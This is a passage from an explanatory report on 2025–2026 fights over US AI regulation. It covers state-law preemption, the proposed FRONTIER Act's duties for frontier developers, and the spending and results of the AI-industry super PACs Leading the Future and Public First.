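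Neither side won the lawsuit, because the judge never ruled on whether the law was constitutional. On April 27 the court approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, xAI would wait to seek an injunction, and the state would not enforce the law until two weeks after a decision on the injunction. Governor Jared Polis signed the milder replacement on May 14. The lawsuit was probably not his only reason, since he had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

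xAI has done worse in California. A federal court refused to block AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In August a federal judge was still considering whether to suspend Minnesota's nudify ban, as Constantin reported.

The Federal Trade Commission took until July 1 to propose the policy statement Trump had asked for. In the proposal, the commission claims that federal law implicitly preempts a state law like Colorado's original act where the two conflict, although a policy statement alone cannot override state law. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the commission's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

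### From a bare ban to federal safety duties

While the defense bill was pending, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* asked which state laws Congress should preempt and what should replace them. The White House partly answered these questions in a legislative framework of March 20, 2026. It proposed barring states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", while letting them enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

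Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went much further. On June 4 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and on July 23 they introduced a revised version of its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act.

| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
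|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Most laws that regulate AI | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| Federal duties for developers | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, obedience to emergency orders |
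| Status in December 2026 | Removed by the Senate | Partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

The June draft would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version that state attorneys general could help enforce. It would also have overridden AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content, without creating equivalent federal duties. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the first group as "federalized" and the second as preempted. The bill itself does not distinguish between the two, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the effect on a state is much the same.

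Safety groups attacked the draft immediately. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the bill turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

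The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption and kept most of the safety rules. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must hire a federally licensed private organization to continually judge whether its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks.

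If that organization finds that a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. A company could challenge either order in court. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

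These duties are considerably heavier than those in SB 53, which doesn't require audits or create any power to stop a model. In this respect the bill is closer to SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it would spare most startups. The investors would get a single national rule, but it would bring back some of the requirements they had defeated in California.

The bill would also do little about the state laws that are hardest on startups. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act let states regulate how businesses use and deploy AI, so the startup with the hiring software would still have to read every state's rules on automated hiring. Frontier developers would gain most from uniformity, but the state laws that apply to them are already similar.

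Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a press release that Capitol Releases collected, though he wanted some flaws fixed. ARI acknowledged improvements but objected that the preemption had no end date and would take effect immediately, while the market for private safety assessors would take years to develop. The timing objection is a good one, and Congress could meet it by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force. The wording of the bar on "new" state duties is also a problem. Trahan's office says the bar targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but a court might question whether a law already in force is new.

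### What Democratic control may change

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, after the midterm elections. The revised version replaces the bar on new state duties with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

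A floor would address Carson's main criticism but give up most of the uniformity the industry wants. It would also be hard to apply, because a state law might require faster incident reports than the federal one but weaker audits, and somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July version, and a floor would give CCIA less reason to support the bill.

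Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. The current bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and a Democrat will replace Guthrie as committee chair. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the elections could bring a federal standard but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted that a Democratic Congress would prefer a federal law that preserves stronger state rules.

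A federal AI law will still be difficult to pass. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill that leaves California free to go further. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Republicans who want to stop states from exceeding the federal rules will need Democratic votes even to bring a bill to the floor. If neither side gives way, states will keep their power to regulate, which favors the investors' opponents.

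## What did Leading the Future do, and what did its money buy?

Investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future in late August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The network has backed many candidates who were likely to win. It also spent about $8 million trying to keep Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. Bores lost, but the candidate who beat him had co-sponsored the same law. In November, the network lost its biggest contested race.

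### The network and its donors

SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) lists the first backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. They put $100 million toward the effort. The network says it wants Congress to pass a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That is slightly unfair, since a national framework could be strict, as the FRONTIER Act would be, but the network did choose its first opponent because he had written a state law.

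Election filings show that the network had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, each gave $12.5 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from venture capital. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each by November. The two men therefore gave about two-thirds of the roughly $76 million in those filings.

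The network announced a much higher total in April, over $140 million. That figure may include pledges, so the filings are a better guide to what donors had paid.

Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the two arms appealed to opposite sets of voters. In slogans unrelated to AI, an ad for Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, praised him for having "fought back against MAGA", while one for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior".

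### The Fairshake model

The investors copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as raising a very large sum, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties. The punishment is mainly a warning to other politicians. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit almost immediately. If other senators believed Fairshake had caused his defeat, it would not need to attack them too.

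Supporting likely winners is cheaper, earns some goodwill and gives the super PAC a high success rate to advertise. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future did something similar in April, when it pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican House districts, according to Fox News. Donald Trump had already endorsed two of them. But all three had primary opponents, and in a safe district the primary is where money can change who goes to Congress.

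### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's two arms have paid for much of their work through two new Delaware companies. American Mission reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported spending $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting. The payments covered ad time, ad production and consulting.

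Campaign groups must disclose who ultimately receives their money. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's payments to one new company hide the consultants, pollsters and advertisers who end up with the money. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The complaint is plausible, because a new company is unlikely to do so many kinds of work without paying others. But the commission doesn't have enough members to act on the complaint, so nobody has ruled on whether the payments broke the law.

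### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, helps lead it. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which is tied to one super PAC for each party, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Public First opposes preemption unless Congress passes a strong federal standard.

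Public First also supports its allies. It backed Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who helped defeat the moratorium, for governor of Tennessee. In North Carolina's March primary it spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who finished the night ahead by just over 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised over $80 million by June 30. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and it gave another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The company had not mentioned this limit when it announced the first gift in February, and Reuters' *Anthropic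 to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would back candidates.

The limit matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave Public First $1 million himself. Still, it would be wrong to say that Anthropic's $40 million paid for campaign ads. Brockman says he gave his money to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, so it would also be wrong to treat that group as a branch of OpenAI.

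### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. At the time, the legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul had not yet signed it. The network promised to oppose politicians who "play political games with the future of American leadership" on AI.

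Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, says in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) that the network wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would lead to "complete political destruction". Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, also thinks the super PACs were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". This account of the motive is probably right, since people on both sides of the argument give it.

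Bores was a strange candidate to attack. He was one of several people running for the seat of Representative Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring, and he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status", as Weigel wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). Weigel thought the attack helped Bores by making him the first target of a $100 million campaign.

The network's advertisements attacked Bores over his past work at Palantir, a data analysis company that has worked for US immigration authorities. Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. Bores's work there was a more promising subject for attack ads in a Manhattan Democratic primary than AI regulation, since 84 percent of New Yorkers in a June 2025 poll supported the RAISE Act.

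Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that he warned the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and that the spending made him nationally known. By mid-June, rival groups with some funding from Anthropic had spent over $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

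Leading the Future announced its plan to target Bores in November, and Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action the following February. These dates do not support the network's claim that Anthropic and its allies started the spending war. Kovacevich makes a better version of the argument, that the investors might never have formed a super PAC if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws.

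Micah Lasher won the five-candidate primary on June 23, 2026, with 39 percent of the vote. Bores finished a close second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

### How much each side spent, and what it proves

Filings reported at the time showed $8.1 million spent against Bores and $13.1 million for him. Together these nearly equal the $21.3 million that Sledge later counted for the two networks. Other counts are higher mainly because they include more groups. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put the total for Bores at over $18 million, about $12 million of it from Public First. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gave $19 million, and Leading the Future accused its opponents of spending $21 million through five super PACs. Stan's figure of about $15 million for Public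 First alone is harder to reconcile with the others. But even by the lowest total, Bores's supporters spent about 60 percent more than Leading the Future did.

His loss is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked. Lasher also had strong support. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and had endorsements from both men and many local Democratic clubs. Bloomberg also put $10 million behind him. Rogelberg reports that people expected Lasher to win.

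The result doesn't show that the attack failed, either. Bores lost narrowly, and $8 million of hostile advertising could easily have reduced his vote share by a few points. But the ads also made him famous and drew in allies who helped him, and there is no good way to separate these effects.

Leading the Future got very little in terms of policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. After winning, he told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He also supports a moratorium on new data centers, which Bores does not. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

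Carson called the race "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety movement, because the race had shown how much money the movement could raise. Kovacevich replied that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He has a point, since Public First spent more on Bores than its opponents did and Bores still lost. Leading the Future barely celebrated. Its election-night statement did not name Bores and mentioned support for "strong and smart guardrails" on AI.

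### Brockman and Altman

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but they never gave the second half. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction" and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said in a post that no outside political group represented its views.

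Carson says pressure from Public First's super PACs caused OpenAI to distance itself. The Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC that favors regulation, credits pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's decision. Both groups have an interest in claiming credit, but Brockman's message points to trouble inside OpenAI. Some employees had criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would give over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance.

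In October, a month before the general election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president had been one of the largest donors.

### What happened in November

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and much less on the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

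Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks the companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI and data centers. He may be right, though he is an opponent. A network that wants allies in Congress from either party also has a good reason to spend early, because most House seats are safe for one party and the primary decides who fills them.

On November 4, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the competitive races that news organizations had called and in which either of the two AI networks had spent money.

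| Race | Network | What it spent | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), in her primary runoff and the general election | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost |
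| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other contested general election race. Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million rather than $4.1 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In Montana's 1st District, which Fox News described in April as reliably Republican, American Mission had spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint. That race was still too close to call on November 4.

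Five races are too few to show which network chose better, and nearly all of this money supported or opposed Republicans in a year when Democrats won both chambers. Public First's candidate in Alabama lost too, and its success in Colorado followed the national trend. White's headline figure is that crypto and AI super PACs put $74.7 million into the losing side of competitive races. Most of that was crypto money, including $64 million spent in Ohio in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

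Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger at data centers helped Democrats in key races. But a voter can oppose a data center because of electricity prices and have no opinion about preemption. In research by the polling firm Blue Rose, published before the election, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen faster than any other.

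### Did the threat change how legislators acted?

A super PAC that follows the Fairshake model can succeed even when its candidates lose, as long as legislators fear it. At first, operatives in both parties privately said that Leading the Future's money made it one of three forces that every campaign in a competitive primary had to consider, according to a news story that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted.

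If Leading the Future's money had an effect, it was most likely the weakening of the RAISE Act, though nothing public connects the super PAC to Hochul's decision. She insisted on the changes in December 2025, a month after the network announced its campaign against Bores. But the technology industry was already lobbying her directly, and matching California's law was a simpler reason for her to want the changes.

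Later events suggest that the threat was not very effective. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. In July, a month after the primary, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill that would impose heavier duties on developers than SB 53 does. A person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that Leading the Future was unlikely to run another negative campaign of that kind against a candidate. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of the network. His group supports regulation, but his explanation makes sense: a legislator who writes an AI safety bill can now hope that the pro-regulation camp will match the money spent against them.

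This evidence omits bills that nervous legislators decided not to write, since those leave no public record. The protection is also less certain for state legislators, who write most AI laws. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that AI groups have begun spending on state races too. A few hundred thousand dollars can matter a great deal in a small legislative district, and Public First may not help in every one.
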